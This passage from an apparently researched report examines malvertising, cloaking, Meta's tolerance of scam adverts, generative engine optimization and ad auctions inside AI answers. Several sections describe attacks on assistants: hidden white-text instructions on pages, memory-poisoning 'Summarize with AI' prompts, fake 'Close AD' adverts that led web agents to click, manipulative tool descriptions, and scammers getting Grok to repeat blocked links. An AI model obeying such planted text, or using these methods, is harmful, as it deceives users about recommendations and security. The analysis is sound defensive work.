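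Infoblox has moderate-to-high confidence that several fraudulent campaigns came from PropellerAds' own infrastructure, but it has not verified that the company's staff directed them. PropellerAds, which has described itself as "nothing more than an automated intermediary" (The Hacker News, 2025), had earlier denied wrongdoing. Scoop's *VexTrio Unveiled* (2025) reports that Infoblox makes similar accusations about VexTrio, which it describes as a criminal enterprise controlling nearly 100 companies in advertising and other industries. An advertising executive whom researchers linked to VexTrio told Krebs on Security (2025) that his group had no connection with VexTrio, though the group, as a big player, had to deal with fraudulent publishers and fake clicks.

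These denials are hard to disprove because a careless network and a crooked one both carry criminals' adverts, and both can blame a customer further up the chain. Domain records and shared servers are good evidence of which companies handled the traffic, but much weaker evidence of what their managers knew.

### The steps of review

Advert review usually begins when an advertiser opens an account and continues after its adverts are live. Platforms generally use some mix of identity checks, automated scanning, human review, checks of the page an advert leads to, and action on complaints.

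An identity check can establish that a company exists, but criminals can register companies too. They can also take over an honest advertiser's account and inherit its good record. Confiant lists account abuse and weak checks on new customers among the ways attackers get in, and notes that once inside, they benefit from the trust each company places in the next. Resale makes this worse because a platform that approves another network in effect accepts that network's customers without checking them itself.

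Automated scanning compares an advert's words, pictures and code with known patterns. To avoid a match, some attackers scramble their code, and others replace Latin letters with identical-looking Cyrillic ones so that a filter searching for a famous name misses it. Using a language model as the reviewer should help because it can consider what an advert means, but it is also open to prompt injection. In March 2026 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described its first observed case of someone hiding text in a web page to get past an AI advert reviewer. This single case doesn't show how often the technique works.

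Human reviewers can be good at recognising deception when they see the real page. For *Paid to Look Like Truth* (Papadogiannakis, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026), a study of adverts disguised as news articles, two people independently classified the pages behind 1,000 adverts and agreed on 97.7% of them. But they knew what kind of deception to look for, and no advertiser was specifically hiding pages from them. Reviewers at a large platform have far more adverts to check, and their rules may not cover what they find.

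Singapore's police sent Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, 146 examples of scams, and Meta's staff decided that only 23% broke the platform's rules, according to a November 2025 Reuters investigation based on Meta's internal documents (reprinted on The Pulitzer Prizes' page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*). The rest broke the spirit of the rules but not the letter. They included offers of fake concert tickets and job adverts from people falsely claiming to represent large technology companies.

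Checks of the landing page, where a click leads, fail mainly because of *cloaking*, showing reviewers a harmless page and targets a different one. Attackers guess who is visiting from signals such as the visitor's browser and network. In the 2011 campaign, the attackers' ad network redirected only visitors who used Internet Explorer, and redirected each internet address only once, so anyone who returned saw an ordinary advert. The next site in the chain also excluded visitors from Amazon's cloud, where an automated checker might well be running. The attackers used more than 24 ad networks, and Google's Safe Browsing service blocked none of them.

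Criminals can now get cloaking from ordinary marketing software. Keitaro, a commercial product, lets advertisers track campaigns and send different visitors to different pages, such as by country or device. Over four months from October 2025, Infoblox and Confiant found about 15,500 domains using it for malicious purposes (Infoblox, *Inside Keitaro Abuse*, 2026). Confiant tracks around 30 malvertising groups in a typical 90-day period, and Infoblox reports that eight of them used Keitaro. Keitaro's developer responded quickly to reports of abuse and cancelled the accounts of more than a dozen criminal groups, but many others used unlicensed copies that it could not cancel. There were also too many domains for the researchers to document them all.

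*Cloaking Drives 68% of Ad Suspensions in Escalating Digital Fraud War* (Patterson, 2026) reports that PropellerAds attributes 68.1% of its account suspensions in the first quarter of 2026 to cloaking. The figure covers only the accounts PropellerAds caught, and Infoblox accuses the company of tolerating the same abuse.

A landing page can also change after approval. Confiant documented a case in which attackers broke into a real advertiser's website and added a fake verification prompt that tricked visitors into running malicious code. The site may have been clean when a reviewer looked. To catch such changes, a platform would have to keep checking landing pages for as long as the adverts ran, from connections that a cloaking system wouldn't recognise, and that costs much more than one check before launch.

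Complaints are the last safeguard. They come after somebody has seen the scam, but can still stop it spreading if the platform acts on them. In 2023 Meta's safety staff estimated that Facebook and Instagram users sent about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters messaging them, and that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96%. Meta could also be slow to act against advertisers. An employee began circulating a weekly profile of the "Scammiest Scammer", the advertiser with the most complaints about scams. When Reuters checked five of the accounts in one of these weekly reports, two were still active more than six months later.

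### Adverts that look like news

Some deceptive adverts rely more on looking respectable to readers than on hiding from reviewers. An *advertorial* is an advert written and designed to look like a news article. Papadogiannakis and colleagues studied advertorials that readers reach by clicking an advert on a real news site. The advertorial is on the advertiser's website, but readers who trust the news site may extend some of that trust to the advertorial.

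The researchers chose 450 news sites using popularity data from 59 countries. Between October 2024 and February 2025, they visited each site five times from each of three locations, two in the European Union and one in the United States, and collected 186,124 distinct advert links. Their software counted a page as a problematic advertorial only if it had the structure of an advertorial and outside security services flagged its domain as suspicious. From each location, a little over a third of the news sites carried at least one advert leading to such a page. These sites included CNN, Euronews and The Guardian.

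This is probably an underestimate. In a test on 731 landing pages that the researchers had sorted by hand, their method produced no false positives but found only about 60% of the advertorials.

Taboola and Outbrain, two networks that place recommended links among news stories, served about 64% and 31% of the adverts that led to problematic advertorials. Google and Microsoft also served some, and the researchers checked a random sample of 100 by hand and confirmed them all. A network's share could be large because it places many adverts on news sites, because its review is weak, or both. Separating these explanations would require knowing what proportion of each network's own adverts were bad.

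Nearly 45% of the advertorials promoted health products or services, compared with 6% of ordinary adverts. Many carried a legal notice that the page was an advert, but the typical notice was 96% of the way down the page. About 42% of the notices fell below the web's minimum standard for contrast between text and background. Some sites also tried to look innocent by showing an architecture firm's page or an error message at the domain's main address, while keeping the advertorials at other addresses on the same domain. One supposed author appeared, with the same name and photograph, on at least 11 domains.

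### What enforcement costs the platform

Revenue may help explain why a platform would keep an advertiser it already suspects. In late 2024, according to internal documents that Reuters obtained, Meta estimated that about 10% of its revenue that year, or $16 billion, would come from adverts for scams and banned goods. Meta also estimated that its users saw 15 billion adverts a day that showed clear signs of fraud, and that these alone brought in about $7 billion a year.

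Meta's spokesman Andy Stone called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said the company later found that the true figure was lower, because the estimate had counted many legitimate adverts. He declined to give the new figure. He also told Reuters that the documents gave a selective view of Meta's work. He said the company had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising so far in 2025 and had cut user reports of scam adverts by 58% over 18 months.

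According to the documents, Meta banned an advertiser only if its automated systems put the probability of fraud at 95% or higher. If the probability was lower but fraud was still likely, the advertiser could stay but had to pay more to win an auction. If the systems correctly put the probability at 90% for each of a hundred advertisers, about ninety would be fraudsters, and all hundred could keep advertising.

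A simple calculation shows how much weight this threshold gives to honest advertisers. Let $p$ be the probability that an advertiser is a fraudster, $F$ the cost of leaving a fraudster on the platform, and $H$ the cost of banning an honest business. On average, a ban does less damage than leaving the advertiser alone when

$$p \times F > (1 - p) \times H$$

At $p = 0.95$, the two sides are equal if $H$ is 19 times $F$. A platform that chose its threshold this way would treat one wrongly banned business as seriously as 19 fraudsters who stay. That is easier to justify if the platform counts its own lost sales and leaves out victims' losses. Meta may have set its threshold for other reasons, and the higher prices gave it an option between banning an advertiser and doing nothing, since they could drive away some fraudsters. Stone said tests after Meta introduced the higher prices showed fewer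 scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue.

Other rules also favoured keeping advertisers. Meta blocked a small advertiser only after catching it promoting financial fraud at least eight times, and some big spenders collected more than 500 strikes without losing their accounts. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take action that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, about $135 million. A November 2024 document put Meta's income from the legally riskiest scam adverts alone at $3.5 billion every six months, and $135 million is about 4% of that. Stone said the 0.15% was a projection and not a hard limit.

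Meta's experience with advertisers in China suggests that more effort reduces the problem. A second Reuters report, from December 2025, describes a special team that cut the share of Meta's Chinese advertising revenue coming from scams and other banned adverts from 19% to 9% in the second half of 2024. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. Stone said that Meta had always meant the team to be temporary and that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had not ordered the closure. The documents don't prove what caused the rise, but the timing makes it hard to believe that Meta was already doing all it could.

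### Attacks that borrow an assistant's credibility

In September 2025 scammers used Grok, the assistant built into the social network X, to get around X's ban on links in the main part of promoted posts. The Hacker News' *Grok AI to Bypass Ad Protections* (2025) reports that they paid to promote videos with sexual content as bait and put a link in the small "From:" field under the video, which X apparently didn't scan. Then they replied to the post and asked Grok where the video came from. Grok answered with the link, which everyone reading the thread could see.

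The links led through shady advertising networks to fake verification pages, malware and other scams. Nati Tal of the security company Guardio, who publicised the technique, found hundreds of accounts using it over a few days, each with hundreds or thousands of similar posts. The accounts typically posted for several days before X suspended them. Tal also pointed out that when Grok repeated a link, search engines could rate it more highly. He did not estimate how many people lost money or installed malware.

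Grok answered a simple question, perhaps correctly, from information attached to the post, so the attack did not require it to obey a hidden instruction. X did not allow the link in an advert, but its review apparently did not apply the same rule when Grok, a trusted source, repeated the link in a reply. A prompt injection filter might have missed the attack, but scanning every link in Grok's replies could have caught it.

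Three months later, attackers used search adverts to bring people to published chatbot conversations. Kaspersky (2025) describes adverts that appeared on Google when people searched for terms such as "chatgpt atlas", the name of OpenAI's web browser. The adverts led to a real page on ChatGPT's website, where an attacker had used the sharing feature to publish a conversation. The attacker had got ChatGPT to write what looked like an installation guide, then removed the rest of the exchange. Mac users who followed the guide installed a program that steals data and a back door for later access.

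Malwarebytes' *Google ads funnel Mac users to poisoned AI chats* (2025) describes a similar infection that began with a search for how to clear disk space on a Mac. Investigators found two harmful conversations among the results, one with ChatGPT and one with Grok. The attackers didn't need cloaking to make the address look safe, because the page was on a genuine, well-known website. Huntress' *AMOS Stealer Exploits AI Trust* adds that many people routinely copy commands from chatbots or support forums, so the request would not have seemed strange. The instructions looked like ChatGPT's own advice, and readers could not see what the attacker had asked it for.

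### What the web's record predicts for assistants

The rates above should not be applied directly to adverts in ChatGPT or any other assistant, because none of the sources measured adverts inside a chatbot. They also counted different things. Zarras and colleagues counted distinct adverts, Confiant counted showings, Papadogiannakis and colleagues counted news sites, and Meta counted revenue. Some of the older attacks would also be difficult to repeat in a chatbot. ChatGPT's standard adverts consist of text and a picture, which gives an advertiser no obvious place for code that takes over the browser.

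OpenAI also began with a much shorter advertising supply chain than the open web's, since it runs its own auction. This should make it easier to trace a bad advert to the account that paid for it. But Meta also sells space on its own platforms through its own auction, and by its own estimates had a serious scam problem. A platform that can identify the customer behind a bad advert may still be unwilling to ban them. OpenAI's deals with Magnite and PubMatic have also begun to lengthen its supply chain.

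Cloaking is likely to carry over to assistants with little change, because an advert there still leads to a website that the advertiser controls, and that website can treat reviewers differently from customers. Attackers would also have good reason to advertise in an assistant. The Mac attacks began with searches by people who wanted to fix or install something. People bring the same problems to ChatGPT, where advertisers can use context hints to target those conversations.

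Outside researchers will find it harder to measure malicious adverts in an AI assistant than on public web pages. Li and colleagues could load 90,000 public home pages and see adverts without logging in or typing anything. For a comparable study of an assistant, researchers would need to hold many realistic conversations and follow each advert to its landing page without looking like reviewers.

Confiant found a 300-fold gap between companies facing similar threats, so even a reliable average for the whole web would be a poor forecast for one new platform. It would be more informative to know the platform's threshold for banning a suspect advertiser, how many strikes it allows and how much revenue its safety team may give up. The public learned these numbers for Meta only because Reuters obtained internal documents.

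## Web pages and tools that promote products through the assistant

Criminals who buy adverts have to open an account and get past some kind of review. A seller who wants an assistant to recommend its product can avoid both, because assistants take in untrusted content from web pages and outside tools. The seller can use generative engine optimization (GEO), which means writing pages that models are likely to cite, or prompt injection, which means planting instructions for the model to follow. It can also pay commission to someone whose tool returns the seller's products when the assistant calls the tool. The platform receives no money in any of these cases.

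### Writing pages that models cite

Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "generative engine optimization" in *GEO*. They wanted to help website owners, because people have much less reason to visit a site when an assistant has already answered their question with its facts. Owners also can't see how the assistant picks its sources, so the researchers looked for changes to a page that would make a model use more of it.

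For each of 10,000 questions, the researchers gave GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, the text of the top five Google results. They had a language model rewrite one of the five pages, chosen at random, in nine ways, for example by simplifying the language, adding statistics or repeating words from the question. They measured the page's visibility as its share of the words in the answer, counting the sentences that cited it and giving less weight to later ones.

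They reported gains of up to 40%, a figure that Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a critical survey of 45 studies, traces to one of the nine methods. The average page had a 19.3% share of the answer before rewriting and a 27.2% share once the model had added quotations:

$$\frac{27.2 - 19.3}{19.3} \approx 0.41$$

Adding statistics raised the share to 25.2%. Repeating keywords, an old search-ranking trick, lowered it to 17.7%. The five pages' shares add up to 100%, so one page can gain only if others lose. With added citations, the share of the page that Google ranked fifth rose by 115%, while the share of the page it ranked first fell by 30%.

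None of this tells a seller whether an assistant will find the page, because all five pages were already in the model's input. Martinez splits the chance of a citation into three parts:

$$P(\text{cited}) = P(\text{search runs}) \times P(\text{page retrieved}) \times P(\text{cited once retrieved})$$

Suppose ChatGPT searches the web for 40% of questions about hotels in a certain town, retrieves one hotel's page in 10% of those searches, and cites the page 20% of the time when it retrieves it. The hotel is then cited in 0.8% of answers. If rewriting the page raises the citation rate from 20% to 28%, a gain of 40%, the hotel is cited in 1.1% of answers. But if the rewrite also makes the page harder to find, so that ChatGPT retrieves it in only 7% of searches, the hotel is cited in 0.78% of answers, slightly less than before the rewrite.

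Martinez reports such losses in SAGEO Arena, a test with about 171,000 documents that includes the search step. On average, rewriting the body of a page made it 9% less likely to appear among the top 20 documents and cut its final citations by 6%. In another benchmark, C-SEO Bench, only three of 54 combinations of method and subject area produced a statistically significant gain. The gains also shrank as more competitors adopted the same methods.

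Marketers still repeat the early figure without mentioning its conditions. *Generative Engine Optimization at Scale* (2026), which uses practitioners' definitions, states that quotations, statistics and citations each increase visibility by roughly 25–40%. It describes the original experiment as a test of whether an answer cites a page.

There is even less evidence that GEO brings in customers. In one study that Martinez discusses, visits from ChatGPT to a website grew 5.7-fold after its owner reworked some of the pages, but visits to the unchanged pages also grew 3.5-fold because ChatGPT was growing. After allowing for this, the researchers estimated that the changes had multiplied visits by 1.8, but in one of their own checks they could not rule out chance.

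### Tests on current assistants

Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, tested GEO on recent assistants with real web pages. They invented 80 brands and published six product pages for each, an original and five rewrites by different GEO methods. The six products had the same specifications and almost the same price, so the pages differed mainly in their descriptions and customer reviews. They gave the addresses of the six pages to ChatGPT (running GPT-6), Gemini 3.6 and Grok, and asked each assistant to rank the products.

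Pages revised with one method, CORE, came first for 76% of the brands on ChatGPT, 68% on Grok and 66% on Gemini. If the wording made no difference, each page would come first about 17% of the time. CORE adds text to a page, has a model rank the page against its competitors, and keeps revising the text to move the page closer to the desired rank. For products that still weren't coming first, the researchers also fed ChatGPT's rankings back into the process, so the ChatGPT result partly reflects tuning on the same model used in the test.

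Claude Sonnet 5.5 usually put CORE's version last, and it put the plain original first more often than any rewrite. Kong and colleagues gave Claude the text directly instead of having it open the pages. This probably doesn't explain the difference, since four other models that also received the text directly put CORE's version first most often.

The Gemini result looks fragile as well. With equal prices and the links in shuffled order, CORE won for 82.5% of the brands. When the order was fixed, CORE won for only 24% with its link last and 29% with its link first. A seller who paid for the method because of the 82.5% figure might be badly disappointed.

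Kong and colleagues supplied the web addresses, so their test skips the search step, which may be the hardest part for a new company. Martinez cites a study of 112 startups in which ChatGPT recognised 99% of the products by name but mentioned them in only about 3% of its answers to general questions about that kind of product.

A web page can easily get found when hardly anyone else has written about its subject. In early 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published a page on his own website that ranked technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first and cited an invented contest in South Dakota. He told Pierre-Louis in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews were repeating this as fact within 24 hours. Germain had also invented traffic police who were good at hula-hooping, and Pierre-Louis found them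 in an AI Overview during the interview.

A Business Insider reporter tried to take the hot dog title with her own web page and failed. Germain thinks his claim had more support by then because his BBC article and a couple of blog posts had repeated it, even though the BBC article explained that it was false.

The trick is easy when nobody else has answered the question, and it should be much harder for a question like "best hotel in Paris". But Germain also found assistants drawing on companies' promotional material for questions about health products and personal finance. He mentions a study in which ChatGPT was asked for the best product of some kind and, in about 44% of cases, cited a company's own list that ranked the company first. Google and OpenAI told him they already knew about the problem and were working on it.

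### Planting text that the model obeys

Germain's pages contained false statements but no instructions. A page can also include text addressed to the model. Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) tested this on Bing Copilot, Microsoft's search assistant at the time, in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, using web pages they had built for invented cameras. On one page, they hid tiny white text telling the model that the page's camera was the best one to buy and to mention no other. Bing Copilot then recommended that camera 2.5 times as often as a comparable one. Without the hidden text, it had always recommended both, so the attack worked by making it leave out the other camera.

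The researchers also compared an invented camera with real ones from established brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm. Hidden text raised the invented camera's recommendation rate from 34.0% to 59.4%, about the same as the real cameras' 57.9%.

In most of these tests the researchers told the assistant to search their own website, so again the product was easy to find. They reported the weakness to the affected companies in March 2024, and Microsoft acknowledged it and began building more protection. The rates they measured are a poor guide to current products. They also found that the text didn't always need to contain an instruction, and this finding may hold for longer. Sometimes greeting the model with "Hello Bing" and praising the product was enough, and a filter that looks only for instructions could miss that.

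Nestaas and colleagues also tested what happens when several of four competing sellers attack at once. The sellers faced a prisoner's dilemma. Each did better by attacking, whatever the others did, but as more of them attacked, they all got fewer recommendations than if none had. Claude 3 Opus often refused to recommend anything when several sellers attacked at once.

Ordinary companies have since begun planting text of their own. Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts meant to plant a favourable note in an assistant's memory. The prompts came from 31 businesses, including one that sold security products, in more than a dozen industries such as health and finance.

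The prompts typically sit behind a "Summarize with AI" button on a web page. Clicking the button opens an assistant with a request already filled in to summarize the page and then remember the company as a trusted source. Some of the prompts contained complete marketing copy. If the assistant saves the note about the company, that note can bias a recommendation weeks later, when the reader has forgotten about the button. Anyone can install free software that adds such buttons to a website, and its makers market it as a way to build a presence in AI memory.

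A common precaution is to treat the text of a web page as untrusted. The button also gets around this, because it puts its instruction in the box where the user types, so the instruction looks like the user's own request.

Since the count comes from links in emails, it doesn't show how many websites have such buttons. Microsoft also did not publish a success rate. It found that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. Microsoft has added filters for known attacks to Copilot, and users can view and delete what Copilot remembers about them.

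Adverts on ordinary websites can carry planted text too. A *web agent*, an assistant that operates a browser for the user, reads the adverts on the pages it visits. In *AdInject*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) made adverts that contained only text and a link, as a normal advertising network would require. The text claimed that the advert was blocking the page and that the agent had to click "Close AD" to continue its task, but the link led to the advertiser's site. In most of the set-ups, the agents clicked more than half the time. A specific warning in the agents' instructions reduced the clicks but did not eliminate them.

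Those agents ran on models from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates won't apply to current models. The researchers also counted a click as a success, though many agents went on to finish their original task. Still, an advertiser could use this route without dealing with the assistant's maker. It would only need to get the advert past an ordinary ad network's review, and those reviews miss a lot.

### How tool descriptions sway a model's choice

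Assistants choose between tools largely by their names and descriptions, which suppliers write and users rarely see. Nestaas and colleagues gave GPT-4 and Claude 3 a choice of tools for fetching news and changed one tool's description. In the most extreme case, the model chose the altered tool 7.2 times as often as a comparable rival. Wildly exaggerated claims about the tool or its competitors worked even without an instruction to choose it, but ordinary boasting, such as calling the tool the best source of news on the internet, wasn't enough.

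*Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer et al., 2026) summarises newer experiments on the same question. Manipulative wording in a tool's name or description makes agents prefer an attacker's MCP server, which can then collect service fees or advertising income. Agents also favour items that have a good position in a list or promotional wording. A "Sponsored" label makes agents less likely to choose an item, but this effect is weaker if the system prompt tells the agent that it works for a booking platform.

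Because of that penalty, an honest hotel-booking tool that labels its paid listings could lose sales to one that doesn't, and the traveller might not see the label or the reason for the agent's choice.

### A census of adverts in tool results

In all of those experiments, researchers wrote the adverts and descriptions themselves. Pouryousef and colleagues took a census in November 2026 to find out what real MCP servers return. They gathered 332,130 server addresses from directories, software packages, security certificates and other public records. Of these, 101,363 were open, meaning they responded without a password and listed what they offered.

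A language model wrote suitable questions for the tools on these servers. The researchers sent them only to tools that look things up, to avoid changing anything or charging advertisers, and got usable results from 79,892 servers. Language models then checked suspicious cases against a written definition. An item counted as an advert only if something visible showed a paid relationship, such as a sponsored label or an affiliate code, which earns somebody a commission if the user buys.

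The researchers found evidence of adverts on 579 of the open servers (0.57%). On 495 servers it was in the tool descriptions and other information that the server supplies about itself, and on 226 it was in the tool results; 142 servers were in both groups. Adverts were even rarer in packages that people install on their own computers, appearing in 52 of 122,656 (0.04%).

Although 173 advertising networks now offer to reach people through chatbots and agents, the researchers could trace few of the adverts to them. The owners of about half of the 226 servers had inserted the adverts themselves, and on most of the other servers the researchers could not tell who had. Most of the owners' adverts were affiliate links, often attached to results that might have appeared anyway. Sponsored items were much less common, with 197 on nine servers. Owners add these to the results, which can change what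 the model has to choose from.

Qiu and Mei treat platform security as the remedy for third-party steering. That suits an attacker who hides instructions in a page, but it fits less well when a server owner earns an ordinary commission from a shop, since the remedy would usually be to tell the buyer about the commission.

Some servers also adapted their adverts to the question. On average, asking about the same subject with an intention to buy brought up substantially different adverts, whereas repeating a question brought up nearly the same ones. The disclosure did not adapt in this way. Pouryousef and colleagues checked 6,499 adverts for five elements that they took from American and European rules on advertising:

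| What the advert disclosed | Share of the 6,499 adverts |
|---|---|
| The advertiser's name | 30.0% |
| The commercial relationship | 28.7% |
| A sponsored label | 9.3% |
| Separation from unpaid results | 6.5% |
| Why the user was getting this advert | 5.5% |
| None of the five | 42.2% |

No advert had all five elements, and 64.9% of the links hid their destination. Most of these links went first to the server owner's site and the rest to an affiliate network, and their addresses did not show which shop they led to. An owner may have an innocent reason for using such a link, such as counting clicks, but an agent has to open it to find out where it leads.

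These are percentages of adverts, not servers, so a few servers that return many adverts could have a large effect on them. They also don't show how often people encounter adverts, because the researchers had no usage data for the servers.

### Why the census is a lower bound

The researchers could not examine another 159,724 servers because they required a login. A large travel or shopping company might well put its tools behind one. On the open servers, they tried only tools that seemed safe to call, with a small set of questions, on a few dates and from one location. They never called about 108,000 of the tools they had judged suitable, mostly because servers stopped responding or the testing software quit after repeated errors.

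The definition of an advert also excludes some paid placements. If a hotel pays a server's owner to list it first, and the owner adds no label or affiliate code, the result looks like any other and the census counts it as unpaid. The method is therefore worst at finding sellers who conceal the arrangement completely. Allowing for servers they did not examine closely, the researchers estimate statistically that 496 servers return adverts, about twice the 226 they confirmed.

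### Who decides whether the reader sees the label

The model that writes ChatGPT's answers doesn't control whether the adverts below them are labelled, but an advert in an MCP tool result reaches the user only through the model. Suppose a booking tool returns a list that begins with "[Sponsored] Hotel A, $140 a night". The model might repeat the label, or it might write that Hotel A is a good choice at $140. In the second case, the traveller reads an advert woven into an answer they trust as the assistant's own, even though the server's owner labelled it properly.

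The model may unintentionally drop the label when it summarises, because a word in brackets is easy to lose when ten listings become two sentences. Pouryousef and colleagues did not study what happens after the server responds, so they did not measure how often this happens. They suggest that servers mark each advert in a standard field, which the assistant's application could display regardless of what the model writes.

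### Where honest promotion ends

Google is one of the few platforms with a published rule on this. On 15 May 2026 it changed its definition of spam to include attempts to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) notes that the change applied existing rules to AI answers and added no new ones. However, Search Engine Roundtable's *Google: Spam Policies Apply To AI Responses* warned that popular tips for getting a brand into AI Overviews might now be against the rules.

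Google can lower the ranking of a site that breaks these policies or remove it from the results. The policies ban hidden text, such as white text on a white background, and the unnatural repetition of keywords. They still allow a news site to publish advertorials for its own readers, and they allow a site to sell links if it marks them in the page's code so that they don't improve the buyer's ranking.

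Google's definition depends on the page owner's intent, which can be hard to judge. A hotel that adds its prices and the date of its last renovation gives travellers useful information. It may also gain citations, since Martinez reports a large controlled experiment in which explicit prices and recent dates made models more likely to cite a page. The owner may have intended both effects.

Martinez proposes judging the change to the page rather than the motive behind it. The facts must stay true, and readers must be able to verify any statistics, reviews and references. The page should inform people and contain no hidden instructions to models. It should also disclose its commercial purpose and treat competitors fairly.

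Nestaas and colleagues' white text clearly fails these tests, as do the memory prompts that Microsoft found. Some standard GEO methods fail them too. Statistics Addition, which Kong and colleagues tested, comes from the original 2023 experiment, and its instructions permit hypothetical data. All 80 descriptions it produced contained numbers that the product's specifications did not support, such as an "18% improvement in heat retention". Kong and colleagues applied every method to both the seller's description and the customer reviews. That was harmless with invented products, but a real shop that did it would be attributing statements to customers who never made them.

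Website owners have a serious argument on their side, because assistants use their work and send them fewer visitors in return. Germain mentions that traffic from Google has fallen by as much as 70% for some kinds of search. Aggarwal and colleagues argue that many small businesses depend on these visits, and in their experiment a low-ranked page gained the most from adding citations. Martinez warns that a strict filter against promotion could penalise small publishers who are only describing what they sell, while a loose one would favour whoever can produce the most text.

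Platforms have to consider what happens when many businesses rewrite their pages for the same model. If every hotel in a town does this, the hotels may all end up with roughly the same standing as before, and the model has more sales talk to process. Platforms also take the blame for the assistant's answers, as Google and OpenAI did when their products repeated Germain's claim about hot dogs.

Banning invented facts and hidden instructions would burden honest publishers very little, and it would cover the worst cases above. Martinez's test of disclosure is harder to apply. When a company's website ranks the company's own product first, anyone who visits can see who wrote the list and discount it. An assistant may repeat the ranking as its own advice without saying who wrote it, and the company can't make the assistant include that information.

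## How adverts are written into answers and how readily models promote sponsors

The business that runs an assistant can put a product into its answers directly, while a company that ranks its own product first can only hope that the assistant will repeat the ranking. The business can either auction influence over the text or instruct the model in the system prompt to favour sponsors. No company has publicly announced an open auction for generated text, but researchers, some of them at Google, have worked out how one could operate. The system prompt method needs no new technology, and two groups have tested how models respond to it.

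### Bidding on each word

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2023) proposes holding an auction at each of these steps. Each advertiser supplies a bid and its own language model, which produces the text the advertiser wants. The auction averages the models' probabilities, weighting each model by its advertiser's share of the total bids.

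Suppose that a hotel bids 3 and an airline bids 1, and that one candidate for the next word is "resort". The hotel's model gives this word a probability of 0.8 and the airline's gives it 0.2:

$$\frac{3}{3+1} \times 0.8 + \frac{1}{3+1} \times 0.2 = 0.60 + 0.05 = 0.65$$

"Resort" therefore comes up 65% of the time, compared with 50% if the two bids had been equal. The chosen word joins the text, both models produce probabilities for the next word, and the auction runs again. When Dütting and colleagues tried this with an invented resort and an invented airline, changing the bids shifted the text smoothly from promoting one, to promoting both together, to promoting the other.

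Deciding what each advertiser should pay is harder, because a model's probabilities don't show how much the advertiser values a slightly different mixture. If its model gives two words probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the advertiser might prefer 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.8 and 0.2, or the reverse. Dütting and colleagues therefore rely only on comparisons where the preference is obvious, and use them to build a version of the second-price auction, in which an advertiser pays the lowest bid that would have produced the same word. Suppose the random draw produces "resort" whenever its probability is above 0.5. The hotel bid 3, but any bid above 1 would have been enough, so it pays 1. This works if the auction averages the probabilities, but not if it averages their logarithms, the other method the researchers considered.

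Dütting and colleagues designed the auction for a space set aside for commercial content, such as one element of a chatbot's screen. Everything in that space is an advert, so a single label would be accurate. If a platform ran the same auction on the answer itself, there would be no one sentence to label, because the bids would slightly change the odds of every word. A hotel could pay for answers that dwell on beach holidays without being named. Qiu and Mei therefore class this kind of auction as framing, the second of their four tiers, rather than as product mention.

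The method would also be cumbersome. Feizi and colleagues point out that advertisers would have to supply probabilities and bids for every token, which could mean hundreds of rounds for one answer.

### Choosing an advert for each passage

*Ad Auctions for LLMs via Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Hajiaghayi, Lahaie and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that runs a separate auction for each passage of an answer. A passage can be a sentence, a paragraph or the whole answer. The system retrieves adverts from a database much as it would retrieve documents, and one advert wins the auction. The model then writes the passage with that advert in its input, mentioning the product and linking to it.

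An advert's chance of winning is its bid multiplied by its relevance, as a share of the total for all adverts. Take the two hotels from the earlier ChatGPT example, where A scored 2.4 and B scored 2.0. In the textbook auction A always wins. Here it wins 55% of the time:

$$\frac{2.4}{2.4 + 2.0} \approx 0.55$$

The system gets this result by multiplying each score by a random factor, picking the highest and charging the winner by the second-price rule. Hajiaghayi and colleagues present the randomness as a compromise between efficiency and fairness to advertisers, since every bidder has some chance of winning. *LERA* (2026) adds that choosing adverts first is practical because the auction ends before the computationally intensive work of writing begins.

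In the researchers' tests, a separate auction for each passage raised more revenue, while choosing several adverts together kept the text closer to an answer without adverts. The researchers measured closeness by comparing embeddings, so an answer could score well and still recommend a worse hotel. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) similarly points out that auctions that judge quality by resemblance to the unsponsored answer do not measure whether a person benefited.

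The link shows where the product appears, so a platform could label that sentence. But the model never writes a version of the passage without the advert, so nobody can see which hotel it would otherwise have discussed. Because each passage continues from the ones before it, an advert in the first paragraph can also affect the third.

### Adding adverts to a finished answer

*Sponsored Question Answering* (Mordo, Tennenholtz and Kurland, 2024) describes a platform that merges an ordinary answer with each candidate advert. Each advertiser then bids on its own merged version. If the question is which textbook most American courses use to teach Python, and the answer is Book X, a bookshop's version might begin with a statement that the shop stocks Book X.

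The platform adds each advertiser's bid to its estimate of what that advertiser's version of the answer is worth to the user, then shows the version with the highest total. Suppose hotel A's version is worth 6 to the user and A bids 3, while hotel B's version is worth 4 and B bids 4. A wins by 9 to 8. It pays only 2, the amount it needed to match B's total. A large enough bid can still outweigh the user's interests. If B had bid 6, it would have won by 10 to 9, and the user would have received the worse answer.

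Mordo and colleagues also allow for a commercial agreement about how much the merged text emphasises the advert. The reader sees only the merged text, but the platform also has the original answer and could save it so that an auditor can compare the two.

In *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a system that places adverts between the sentences of an answer without changing the sentences or their order. Advertisers submit finished adverts in advance, and the system inserts some of them. This lets the platform check an advert before it runs and mark it wherever it appears.

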